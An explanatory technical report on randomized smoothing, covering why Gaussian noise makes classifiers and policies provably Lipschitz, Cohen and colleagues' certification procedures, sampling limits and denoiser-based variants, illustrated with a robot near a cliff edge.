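# Adding noise on purpose: what randomized smoothing guarantees for classifiers and policies

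## What does a system gain by adding noise to itself?

In randomized smoothing, a machine-learning system adds random noise from a known distribution to its own inputs or actions. Its average behaviour then changes gradually where it would otherwise switch abruptly from one output to another, with a provable limit on how fast it can change. An adversary can change the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes, by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) applied randomized smoothing to these classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended the technique to policies, the rules an agent uses to choose actions based on its observations.

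### A robot at a cliff edge

A robot drives across a plateau towards a cliff and aims to stop at distance x from the edge, where a negative x means a point in the air beyond it. If the robot stops exactly where it aims, its failure probability (here, the chance of going over) is 0 for every positive x and 1 for every negative x. A boundary like this, where the outcome of the noiseless system jumps from safe to disastrous, is a sharp hazard.

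The robot now adds a random distance ε to its target, so that it stops at x + ε. It draws ε from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation σ, called the noise scale. About two-thirds of draws land within σ of zero, and about 95% within 2σ. When the noise has many coordinates, as it does for the pixels of a picture, each coordinate gets an independent draw with the same σ.

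Statisticians write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Φ climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into the corresponding z. The robot goes over the edge when x + ε is below zero, which is the same as ε/σ falling below −x/σ, and ε/σ is a standard Gaussian variable. So

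P(failure) = Φ(−x/σ).

Averaging over the noise turns the sudden jump into a smooth slope. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) applies the same averaging to a plain step function and gets the same Gaussian tail, although the exponent in its printed definition is missing a factor of one half.

To say how gentle the slope is, mathematicians use the Lipschitz condition. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance r changes its output by at most L times r. In symbols, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

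|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where the double bars stand for distance. Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864, in a study of Fourier series, according to the short history in Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), *Lipschitz Thinking*. The noiseless cliff has no such L. Two targets on either side of the edge differ by 1 in failure probability however close together they are, and the closer they are, the larger L would have to be. Brau and colleagues point out that classifiers have the same trouble: the answer jumps at the border between two classes, so no classifier that ever changes its answer is Lipschitz in the strict sense.

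The smooth curve does have a Lipschitz constant. Φ(−x/σ) is steepest at the edge, where its slope has size 1/(σ√(2π)), or roughly 0.4/σ. If σ is half a metre, moving the target by ten centimetres changes the failure probability by at most 0.08, wherever the robot was aiming. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the failure probability gives −x/σ, a straight line that falls by 1 for every σ of distance, and much of the theory of smoothing is simpler on that scale.

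Two names cover the general case. The base function h is the original system before anyone adds noise, and it may jump anywhere. The smoothed function ĥ is the average of the base function's output over the noise, taken separately at each input:

ĥ(x) = E[h(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

E stands for the average, and N(0, σ²I) for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. In the cliff example, h is the step from 1 down to 0, and ĥ is Φ(−x/σ). For a classifier, h can equal 1 when the base classifier answers "cat" and 0 otherwise. Then ĥ(x) is the probability that the base classifier answers "cat" under noise, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest such probability. A short proof shows that Gaussian averaging makes any base function with outputs between 0 and 1 Lipschitz, even if the base function is discontinuous.

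None of this has made the robot safer. A target 2σ short of the edge carried no risk at all without noise, and now the robot goes over about 2.3 times in a hundred. (A target slightly beyond the edge has become less than certain death, which is a poor sort of consolation.)

### Why anyone would want a gradual risk

If L is known, safe experience at one point is evidence about nearby points. If the failure probability at x is p, it is at most p + L·‖x − x′‖ at x′. Without such a bound, a robot that has stopped safely a thousand times at thirty centimetres can't infer anything about stopping at twenty-nine. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, base a theory of learning without fatal mistakes on a related condition. They assume that when an agent copies the action its mentor would take in a similar situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe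 drops by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Engineers also used noise in training. Many training methods improve a policy by following the slope of its cost, but a step function is flat on both sides of its jump and has no defined slope at the jump itself. Averaging the function over noise smooths it into a curve with a nonzero slope everywhere. Suh and colleagues show that computing the original step's slope at each sample and averaging the results still gives exactly zero, with no visible scatter to reveal the error. They also describe a ball that should strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Following the noiseless slope pushes the ball's path outwards until it misses the bar. The noisy cost has a local optimum safely within the range of paths that hit the bar, because some noisy throws miss and their cost enters the average.

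Averaging over noise changes the problem being solved. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, find that the smoother the objective becomes, the further it departs from the original. Some engineers therefore use noise only during training. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train a noisy policy and then switch the noise off before deployment, partly because real applications often require predictable behaviour for safety and traceability. This is sensible for their purpose, but it would void a guarantee that risk changes gradually, because a robot that trained with noise and drives without it faces the original abrupt step in risk.

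### Chance, ignorance and chosen noise

A failure probability can be smooth without any added noise. Gusts of wind can smooth it by making the robot's stopping point random, and fog can smooth it in a different sense by hiding exactly where the edge is. The gusts create aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real chance, while the fog creates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing a fact that is already settled. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives the literal meanings of the two terms as "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure of the word as of the coin, but can look up the word in a dictionary, which is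 no help in predicting the toss.

Structural engineers have long dealt with chance that is already in the world, and their formulas look much like the one for the cliff. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, consider a structure that fails when the load exceeds its resistance, both of them Gaussian. With a mean resistance of 50 and a mean load of 20, and standard deviations of 10 and 4, the failure probability is Φ(−30/√(10² + 4²)), about 0.0027. The curve is smooth, but those four numbers have to be estimated, and Li and colleagues regard perfect knowledge of them as almost impossible in practice. The result is sensitive to them. If the standard deviation of the resistance were 12 instead of 10, the failure probability would be about 0.0089, more than three times as high.

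Earthquake engineering shows how unreliable the estimate can be when failures are few. A fragility curve gives the probability that a piece of equipment fails as a function of the intensity a of the shaking. In *Robust a posteriori estimation of probit-lognormal seismic fragility curves*, Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues (2025) study the usual model, Φ((log a − log α)/β), in which α is the intensity at which half the equipment fails and β sets the width of the slope, much as σ does at the cliff. Both must be estimated from tests that record only failure or survival. If no test ends in failure, or if every failure happens at a higher intensity than every survival, the data cannot determine β, and the fitted curve may collapse into a step. An agent that has never caused a disaster has the first kind of record. The curve's smoothness also comes partly from the choice of formula, and Van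 Biesbroeck and colleagues call the model's assumption a strong one and expect it to produce biased estimates.

Ignorance can produce the same smooth curve as noise. Suppose fog hides the edge of the ravine, and the robot's belief about where the edge lies is Gaussian with standard deviation s around a best guess. If the robot aims x short of that guess and stops exactly there, it should put its chance of failure at Φ(−x/s). But the edge has a fixed location, so repeated stops at this one target would all end safely or all end in the ravine. Once the robot measures the edge with a laser, the curve becomes a step again. Fragility curves can be read in a similar way. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes* (2017) interprets such a curve as the distribution of the greatest load that the structure can bear without damage. If that load is fixed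 but unknown for a particular building, the curve describes the engineers' information about it.

The border between chance and ignorance depends partly on the model. A richer model may explain what another treats as irreducible noise, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes. This could be true of gusts of wind, but radioactive decay stays random under any model because physical law makes it so. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that a common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, conflicts with the field's own standard measure. In his counterexample, all the training data come from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips, but the question concerns another place, where the label equals a hidden bit. A single observation at the second place would reveal the bit, but no amount of the training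 data can. Similarly, a robot that always stops ten metres short of a cliff cannot learn from ten thousand safe stops how far ahead the edge lies.

The designer avoids most of these difficulties when the robot adds the noise itself. This noise is aleatoric by construction, so a better sensor would not remove it. The designer chose its distribution, so nobody has to estimate σ from accidents. The smoothness can therefore be proved without measuring the world. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the base classifier, and Kumar and colleagues need no model of the agent's environment. Independent gusts on top of the chosen noise would not invalidate the bound, because averaging a gradual curve over more noise leaves it at least as gradual.

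The proof requires that the noise has the stated distribution. A motor that ignores small commands or cuts off large ones would violate this assumption. The proof also limits only how fast the failure probability changes from place to place. The agent has to learn in some other way how high that probability is at any given place.

### Where the noise enters

The cliff robot adds noise to its action, which is the choice of where to stop. Suh and colleagues treat the general version, in which a policy picks an intended action at each step and Gaussian noise shifts it before it takes effect. The outcome can then change only gradually as the intended action changes. This is little help if the intended action itself jumps. If a smudge on the robot's camera moves its intended stopping point from three metres before the edge to three metres past it, half a metre of noise will not keep the robot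 from going over.

For a classifier, the noise is added to the input. The method of Cohen and colleagues classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most frequent answer, and guarantees that no alteration of the image below a certain size can change the most probable class. The noise is typically much larger than these alterations, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that it masks them. The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer, so if the most probable class is wrong, it stays wrong under every alteration below that size.

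Kumar and colleagues add fresh noise to a policy's observations at every step. Their method guarantees a lower bound on the agent's total reward when an adversary falsifies the observations, provided the total change over the episode stays within a fixed limit. Individual actions may still change under attack. Observation noise protects the robot with the smudged camera in a way that action noise cannot, but it doesn't smooth the abrupt change in failure probability at the cliff. A robot that ignores its camera and always stops at the same spot behaves identically with and without observation noise. If the ground erodes until the edge lies behind that spot, the robot's failure probability jumps from 0 to 1.

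A system can also add noise to its policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the policy responds. Montenegro and colleagues present this as an alternative to action noise for exploring during training. The system draws one set of parameters and uses the resulting policy, which may contain no randomness, for a whole episode. Average performance then changes gradually as the centre of the parameter distribution moves, which helps with tuning the policy but does not protect it against a falsified observation.

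## Why does averaging over noise make any function Lipschitz?

The cliff robot's base function jumps only once, while a neural network's output can jump in far more places, some too close together to map. Averaging over the same Gaussian noise puts the same upper limit on how fast each average can change, because the proof assumes almost nothing about the base function except that its values lie between 0 and 1.

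### Two overlapping bell curves

Let h be any such function, and let x and y be two inputs a distance r apart. The one further requirement is that h is measurable, a technical condition that makes its average well defined and that practically every function in engineering meets. At x, the system evaluates h at a noisy point z = x + ε. These points follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x. If g_x(z) is its density, then

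ĥ(x) = ∫ h(z) g_x(z) dz.

The formula at y is the same, with g_y in place of g_x. Moving the input moves the bell curve and leaves h where it was. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

ĥ(x) − ĥ(y) = ∫ h(z) [g_x(z) − g_y(z)] dz.

The right-hand side is largest when h equals 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. This largest value is called the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and an event has probability 0.3 under one distribution, its probability under the other is between 0.2 and 0.4.

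For two Gaussians with the same σ, the bracket is positive at every point nearer to x than to y. The border is the flat surface halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. Only the part of the noise that points along this line can carry a noisy point across the border, and that part is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates the input has. A draw centred on x has to travel r/2 towards y to cross. It therefore stays on x's side with probability Φ(r/(2σ)), while a draw centred on y lands on x's side with probability 1 − Φ(r/(2σ)). The difference between these two probabilities is the total variation distance, so

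|ĥ(x) − ĥ(y)| ≤ 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1.

The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so the right-hand side is at most r/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4 r/σ. The smoothed function is therefore Lipschitz with constant 0.4/σ. Doubling the noise scale σ halves the constant. Replacing the base function with a larger network, a badly trained one, or a table of random zeros and ones doesn't change it.

Some papers give a constant twice as large. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves a linear bound with √(2/π), about 0.8, for σ = 1, and *GREAT Score* (2023) gives the same bound for general σ. The larger constant is correct but looser than necessary. The calculation bounds the size of h by 1 and adds the contributions from both halves of the bell curve, as if h could be −1 on one side and +1 on the other. Because h is never negative, the total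 can be no larger than the contribution from one half.

If h lies between a and b, we can rescale it to (h − a)/(b − a), which lies between 0 and 1. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) does this for a classifier's confidence scores. For a repair bill between 0 and 10,000 euros, the smoothed average changes by at most about 4,000 euros for every σ of distance. A bill with no upper limit has no such bound, since a single point with a very high bill could dominate the average.

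### A sharper form for rare failures

The linear bound treats every starting probability alike. It allows the same change to a risk of one in a thousand as to a risk of one in two, and for the small risk this is far too pessimistic. The sharper theorem measures change on the scale of Φ⁻¹:

|Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) − Φ⁻¹(ĥ(y))| ≤ r/σ.

In other words, Φ⁻¹ applied to the smoothed function is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. Solving for the value at y gives an upper limit,

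ĥ(y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) + r/σ),

and a matching lower limit with a minus sign in place of the plus.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the failure probability at x is 0.001. Φ⁻¹(0.001) is about −3.09. At a point 0.5 away, r/σ is 1, so the failure probability is at most Φ(−2.09), or about 0.018. The linear bound gives 0.001 + 0.399, or about 0.40. The table gives the highest failure probability that each bound allows at several distances from x.

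| Distance from x | Linear bound | Total variation bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.018 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | no limit below 1 | 0.87 | 0.46 |

The first two bounds are weak when failures are rare, because their worst case is a failure probability near one half. The total variation bound is exact at a distance of one σ only if the failure probability rises from 0.31 to 0.69. When the failure probability at x is 0.001, the smoothed function's slope there is at most about 0.0034/σ, less than a hundredth of the linear bound's slope.

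The difference determines whether the guarantee is useful to a designer. If the system may fail at most once in a hundred tries, the sharper bound guarantees that the input can move up to 0.38 from x without breaking that limit, while the linear bound guarantees this only up to 0.011.

Even the sharper bound allows a small risk to grow by a large factor. Moving the input by one σ can multiply a risk of one in a thousand by 18, and a risk of one in a million by about 87. The extreme case is a failure probability of exactly zero, where Φ⁻¹ is minus infinity. Gaussian noise has some chance of reaching every region, so the average can be zero at x only if h is zero almost everywhere, and then the average is zero at every other input too. Cohen and colleagues make the corresponding point about a probability of exactly 1. A robot with Gaussian noise and a cliff anywhere in its world therefore has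 some chance of going over the cliff wherever it aims, though the chance is negligible if it aims a few dozen σ away.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

To prove the sharper bound, we consider all base functions whose average at x is p and find the worst case, which is the one with the highest average at y.

Cohen and colleagues answer this with a lemma about statistical tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. A statistician receives one draw from one of two known distributions and has to decide which it came from. A false alarm means answering "the second" when the draw came from the first, and the decision rule may raise one with probability at most p. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule answers "the second" when the ratio of the second density to the first exceeds a threshold. No other rule with the same false alarm rate recognises the second distribution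 more often.

Any base function with outputs 0 and 1 can be used as a rule for guessing whether a draw came from the bell curve centred on x or the one centred on y, with 1 meaning y. Its average at x is then its rate of false alarms, and its average at y is the rate at which it correctly recognises draws from the curve centred on y. No function, however intricate, can tell the two curves apart better than the best test, which depends only on the curves.

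For two Gaussians, the ratio g_y(z)/g_x(z) works out as the exponential of a linear function of z, and it grows steadily in the direction from x towards y. Points with a high ratio are therefore all the points beyond some flat boundary at right angles to that direction. Mathematicians call such a region a half-space. Suppose the boundary lies at distance k from x on the side of y. A draw centred on x lands beyond it with probability Φ(−k/σ), and setting this equal to p gives k = −σΦ⁻¹(p). Seen from y the boundary is r closer, so a draw centred on y lands beyond it with probability

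Φ((r − k)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

The upper limit stated above is the highest average at y that any base function with average p at x can have. Swapping x and y gives the lower limit.

Nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about h, because the half-space is itself a valid base function and reaches the bound exactly. In the numerical example, the half-space is a cliff whose straight edge lies 1.545 from x. The point y is 0.5 closer, at 1.045 or 2.09σ from the edge, and a robot that aims there fails with probability 0.018. The cliff from the beginning of the report, where Φ⁻¹ of the failure probability is the straight line −x/σ, is therefore a worst case of the theorem. The smoothed average of a base function with more complicated failure regions, such as scattered potholes, changes no faster.

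The bound can be very loose for a particular h. If h is 0.3 everywhere, its average over the noise is also 0.3 everywhere, yet the theorem still allows the same change in the average as for any other h. Someone who knew that h was constant, or that its failure regions were small, could prove a tighter bound.

Salman and colleagues reach the same result by calculus. They start from Stein's lemma, a formula for the slope of a Gaussian average:

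∇ĥ(x) = E[ε · h(x + ε)] / σ².

The formula uses only the values of h, so it works even where h jumps and has no slope of its own. For a given average p, the half-space gives the largest possible slope. Any other function with average p is lower than the half-space at some points beyond the boundary and higher at some points in front of it. Moving the excess across the boundary would keep the average at p and raise the slope, so no other function can have the largest slope. The half-space's slope is the height of the standard bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ. Applying Φ⁻¹ to ĥ divides the slope by that same height, so the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is at most 1/σ at every point. Along the line from x to y, Φ⁻¹(ĥ) can therefore change by at most the length of the line divided by σ.

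### From privacy to a tight bound

The first proofs came from differential privacy, a theory about publishing statistics without exposing individuals. An agency adds noise to a figure before publishing it, so that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the published figure's distribution. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, by Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, first circulated in 2018, applied this idea to images by treating a small change to a picture like a change to one person's record. According to Cohen and colleagues, this method, called PixelDP, was used to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

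A common form of the privacy guarantee bounds the probability of any event under one distribution by a fixed multiple of its probability p under the other, plus a small constant. This bound is a straight line as a function of p. The exact limit Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) is a curve, and any single valid line touches it at one point at most and lies above it everywhere else. A proof that relies on one such line therefore gives a looser bound than the exact limit everywhere except possibly at that point.

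Bai Li, Changyou Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, used information theory to obtain a stronger but still loose guarantee. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues applied the Neyman–Pearson lemma directly and proved the best guarantee possible from the class probabilities at x alone. Their theorem gives a distance within which a classifier's answer stays the same. The next section derives the formula for this distance from the bound above.

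Within months, two groups had independently proved the Lipschitz form. Salman and colleagues put it in an appendix, as a shorter proof of Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, needed the more general statement to protect saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. A pixel's importance score can take any value between 0 and 1, but Cohen and colleagues' lemma deals with outputs of exactly 0 or 1. Levine and colleagues therefore replaced each score with a biased coin, so a score of 0.7 becomes a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.7. The average stays the same, and the lemma applies because it already allows random functions.

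By the theorem, an attack of size r can lower one pixel's smoothed score by at most r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale and raise another's by at most the same amount. If the first pixel leads by at least 2r/σ on that scale, the attack cannot reverse their order. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) states the corresponding theorem for classifiers that return a score for each class. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the lemma to feature encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers for other programs to use.

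### Noise of other shapes

The first half of the argument holds for any noise distribution, not just a Gaussian. The smoothed function changes between x and y by at most the total variation distance between the noise centred on x and the same noise centred on y. The shape of the noise determines how quickly this distance grows as y moves away from x in each direction.

Gaussian noise with the same σ in every coordinate is the same in every direction, so only the straight-line distance r matters. This makes it the natural choice against an adversary whose changes are limited in ordinary length, called the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norm, also common, adds up the absolute changes in all the coordinates. Changing one pixel by 0.5 has size 0.5 in both norms, while changing a hundred pixels by 0.05 each has ℓ2 size 0.5 and ℓ1 size 5.

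Laplace noise suits the ℓ1 norm, and Lecuyer and colleagues used it for that purpose. Its density in each coordinate is proportional to exp(−|u|/b). Shifting the centre by an ℓ1 distance of s changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(s/b), so no failure probability can grow by more than that factor. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, as in the earlier example, b is about 0.35. A shift of 0.5 in a single coordinate can then raise a failure probability from 0.001 to at most 0.0041, compared with 0.018 for Gaussian noise. If the shift has the same ℓ2 length but is spread evenly over a hundred coordinates, the Gaussian bound is still 0.018, but the Laplace factor exceeds a million and the resulting bound is useless, although the true worst case is milder.

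Uniform noise, which is equally likely to land anywhere between −w and w in each coordinate, also fits the ℓ1 norm. In one dimension, the total variation distance is the fraction of the original interval that its shifted copy doesn't cover, which is s/(2w). In many dimensions, s/(2w) is an upper bound, with s the ℓ1 distance. For a standard deviation of 0.5, the Lipschitz constant in one dimension is about 0.58, compared with about 0.80 for Gaussian noise, so uniform noise gives the better linear bound. But it doesn't guarantee that a small failure probability stays small. A disastrous region can lie just beyond the reach of the noise at x but within its reach at y, so a shift of 0.5 can raise the failure probability from 0.001 to 0.29.

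The Neyman–Pearson method becomes impractical when the noise is more complicated. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) aim to protect a classifier against an adversary who corrupts its training data. They train on random subsets of the data and add noise to the examples and their labels. There are so many possible subsets that the ratio of densities is too hard to compute. They instead use f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, which includes total variation. They first bound the divergence that any permitted corruption could cause, then find the worst result over all distributions within that bound. These include every distribution that a permitted corruption could produce and many that none could, so the guarantee is valid but may be looser than necessary. This method lets them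 combine subsampling with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise without a new proof for each combination.

### What the proof assumes

The noise must have the same distribution at every input. For Gaussian noise, this means one fixed σ, and Cohen and colleagues state that theirs does not change with x. If a robot used less noise near the edge than far from it, the two bell curves would differ in width as well as position, and both bounds would need new proofs. A system that discards some of its draws, such as those that look dangerous, also changes the noise distribution. Both cases come up again near a sharp hazard.

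The base function has to be the same at both points, so the input can affect the outcome only through its noisy copy. This condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the cliff has a safety barrier, and a controller raises it whenever the robot's intended stopping point, before the noise, is less than a metre from the edge. With σ at half a metre, a robot that aims 1.01 metres short goes over 2.2 times in a hundred, while one that aims 0.99 metres short never does, because the barrier is up. If the theorem applied, the rate could fall only to about 2.0 in a hundred over those two centimetres. It doesn't apply, because the controller responds to the clean input and so changes the base function when the robot's aim crosses the one-metre mark. A classifier that used the original picture as well as the noisy copies would break the condition in the same way.

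The function h must also stay the same over time. If the edge has crumbled since the robot last stopped safely at x, h has changed, and the record from that stop no longer gives a bound on the risk at y.

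## How is a classifier smoothed and certified?

To change a smoothed classifier's answer, an adversary has to make some other class the most probable under noise. Let A be the most probable class at an input x and B the runner-up, with probabilities p_A and p_B. The Lipschitz theorem limits both, just as it limits the scores of two pixels in a saliency map: moving the input by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ. B therefore cannot overtake A as long as

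Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ.

Solving for r gives the certified radius, the distance within which the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The remaining classes start with probabilities no higher than B's, so they cannot overtake A any sooner than B does. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is about 0.73. If we know only p_A, we must assume that B receives all the remaining probability, so p_B = 1 − p_A. The formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives about 0.64 in the same example.

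These distances are ℓ2 lengths, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 can take one pixel from black to white, or shift a thousand pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness levels. Like the bound behind it, the radius is the largest that anyone can prove from the probabilities alone. If the base classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, smoothing doesn't change its answers, and R is exactly the distance from the input to the boundary.

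### PREDICT: a vote that may end in abstention

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use one procedure (PREDICT) to classify an input and another (CERTIFY) to find the radius.

PREDICT runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for each class. It then tests whether the votes for the top two classes could plausibly have come from tossing a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as those votes did. If it is at most a chosen error rate α, PREDICT returns the leading class; otherwise it abstains. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes shared between two classes, PREDICT abstains at 66 to 34 and returns the leading class at 67 to 33.

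The chance that PREDICT returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer is then at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies, on 4% with 1,000 and on 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

An adversary can make PREDICT abstain most of the time, even inside the certified radius, with a change that brings the top two classes almost level. The certificate guarantees that A remains the top class, but A's lead may be too small to detect with a hundred votes. Cohen and colleagues suggest guarding against this attack by certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a stated lead.

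### CERTIFY: a lower bound on the winner's probability

CERTIFY first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent class as its candidate. It then draws 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how many the base classifier assigns to the candidate. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, which exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY substitutes the bound for p_A in the shortened formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and returns the candidate class with the resulting radius. Otherwise it abstains.

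Suppose σ is 0.5 and the candidate receives 90,000 of the 100,000 votes. For α = 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.632. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.641, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius very little here. Giving all the remaining probability to the runner-up reduces it more, since the full formula gave 0.73 with p_B at 0.05.

CERTIFY uses one sample to choose the class and another to compute the confidence bound, because the bound is valid only for a class chosen before the count. If two classes each have a true probability of one half, a class chosen in advance has at most a 0.001 chance of getting enough lucky votes to put the bound above one half. If CERTIFY chose the winner from the same votes it used for the bound, a lucky count for either class would produce a false certificate, and the error rate could double. A wrong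 choice in the small first sample does little harm, because a class with a true probability below one half will almost always fail the second count.

The error rate α refers to the random noise that CERTIFY draws. For any given image, the chance that CERTIFY returns a radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer can change is at most one in a thousand. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so the expected number of false certificates among them is at most 0.5. In the example with 90,000 votes, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduces the radius only from 0.632 to 0.631.

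### The sampling limit

A finite sample can prove only a finite radius, however robust the classifier is. Suppose the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere, so the true radius is infinite and all n votes agree. If p_A were p, a unanimous vote would have probability pⁿ. The lower confidence bound on p_A excludes values of p for which pⁿ is below α, so the bound is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this is about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.81, so CERTIFY cannot return a radius above about 3.81σ with these settings.

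The limit rises slowly with the number of samples, as the table shows. The times in the table are scaled from the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed for 100,000 samples of one ImageNet picture on a 2018 graphics card.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | Approximate time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 110 seconds |
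| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 18 minutes |

A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes and more than seven hours. The practical way to certify larger radii is to add more noise. With 100,000 samples, the limit is about 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 3.81 at σ = 1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly with at least a given certified radius. Because of this limit, plots of certified accuracy fall gradually as the radius grows, then drop to zero at the limit for each σ.

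### A base classifier that can see through the noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if p_A is high, and an ordinary image classifier does badly on noisy pictures. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 coordinates. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves it a distance of about 97, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that CERTIFY can return at that σ. Cohen and colleagues observe that the noisy pictures hardly overlap with natural ones, so a classifier trained only on clean pictures can't be expected to label them correctly. They therefore add noise with the same σ to the training pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply without this step, both on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in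 ten classes.

Retraining a large network for every σ takes a lot of compute, and it is impossible for someone who can only send pictures to a company's classifier and read the answers. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser, a second network that removes as much of the noise as it can, in front of the existing classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together are just another base function. The guarantee covers only the smoothed version of this combination, so the original classifier on its own is as easy to fool as before.

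Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, noticed that suitable denoisers already existed. Diffusion models, which generate pictures, learn to recover a clean picture x from a mixture

√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where the noise is standard Gaussian and a falls from near 1 to near 0 as the mixture gets noisier. Smoothing produces x + ε instead. Multiplying this by √a gives the right share of x and noise with variance aσ². That variance has to equal 1 − a, so σ² = (1 − a)/a. For σ = 0.5, a is 0.8. The designer finds the step of the diffusion model with this value of a, shrinks the noisy picture by √0.8, and passes it through the model. (Pixels in these models run from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so Carlini and colleagues halve the certified radius before comparing it with other results.)

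A diffusion model normally removes noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues run it once and use its best guess at the clean picture. This is much faster, and classifiers were more accurate on these one-step guesses. They attribute this to the fresh noise that each further step mixes in, which can only destroy information about the original. Without any retraining, the method certified 71% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At radius 3, it certified fewer pictures than classifiers designed for noise. Each sample also takes more computation. Their CIFAR-10 system processes 825 pictures a second, so 100,000 samples take about two minutes, and on ImageNet they used only 10,000 samples per picture.

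Denoised pictures still differ somewhat from the natural ones the classifier learned from, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this mismatch. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, drop the denoiser and adapt the classifier instead. They freeze almost all of a large pretrained network and train a few added parameters on noisy pictures. In their comparison, this method has about a thousandth as many trainable parameters as a diffusion denoiser and reaches similar certified accuracy on ImageNet.

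### Cheaper certificates

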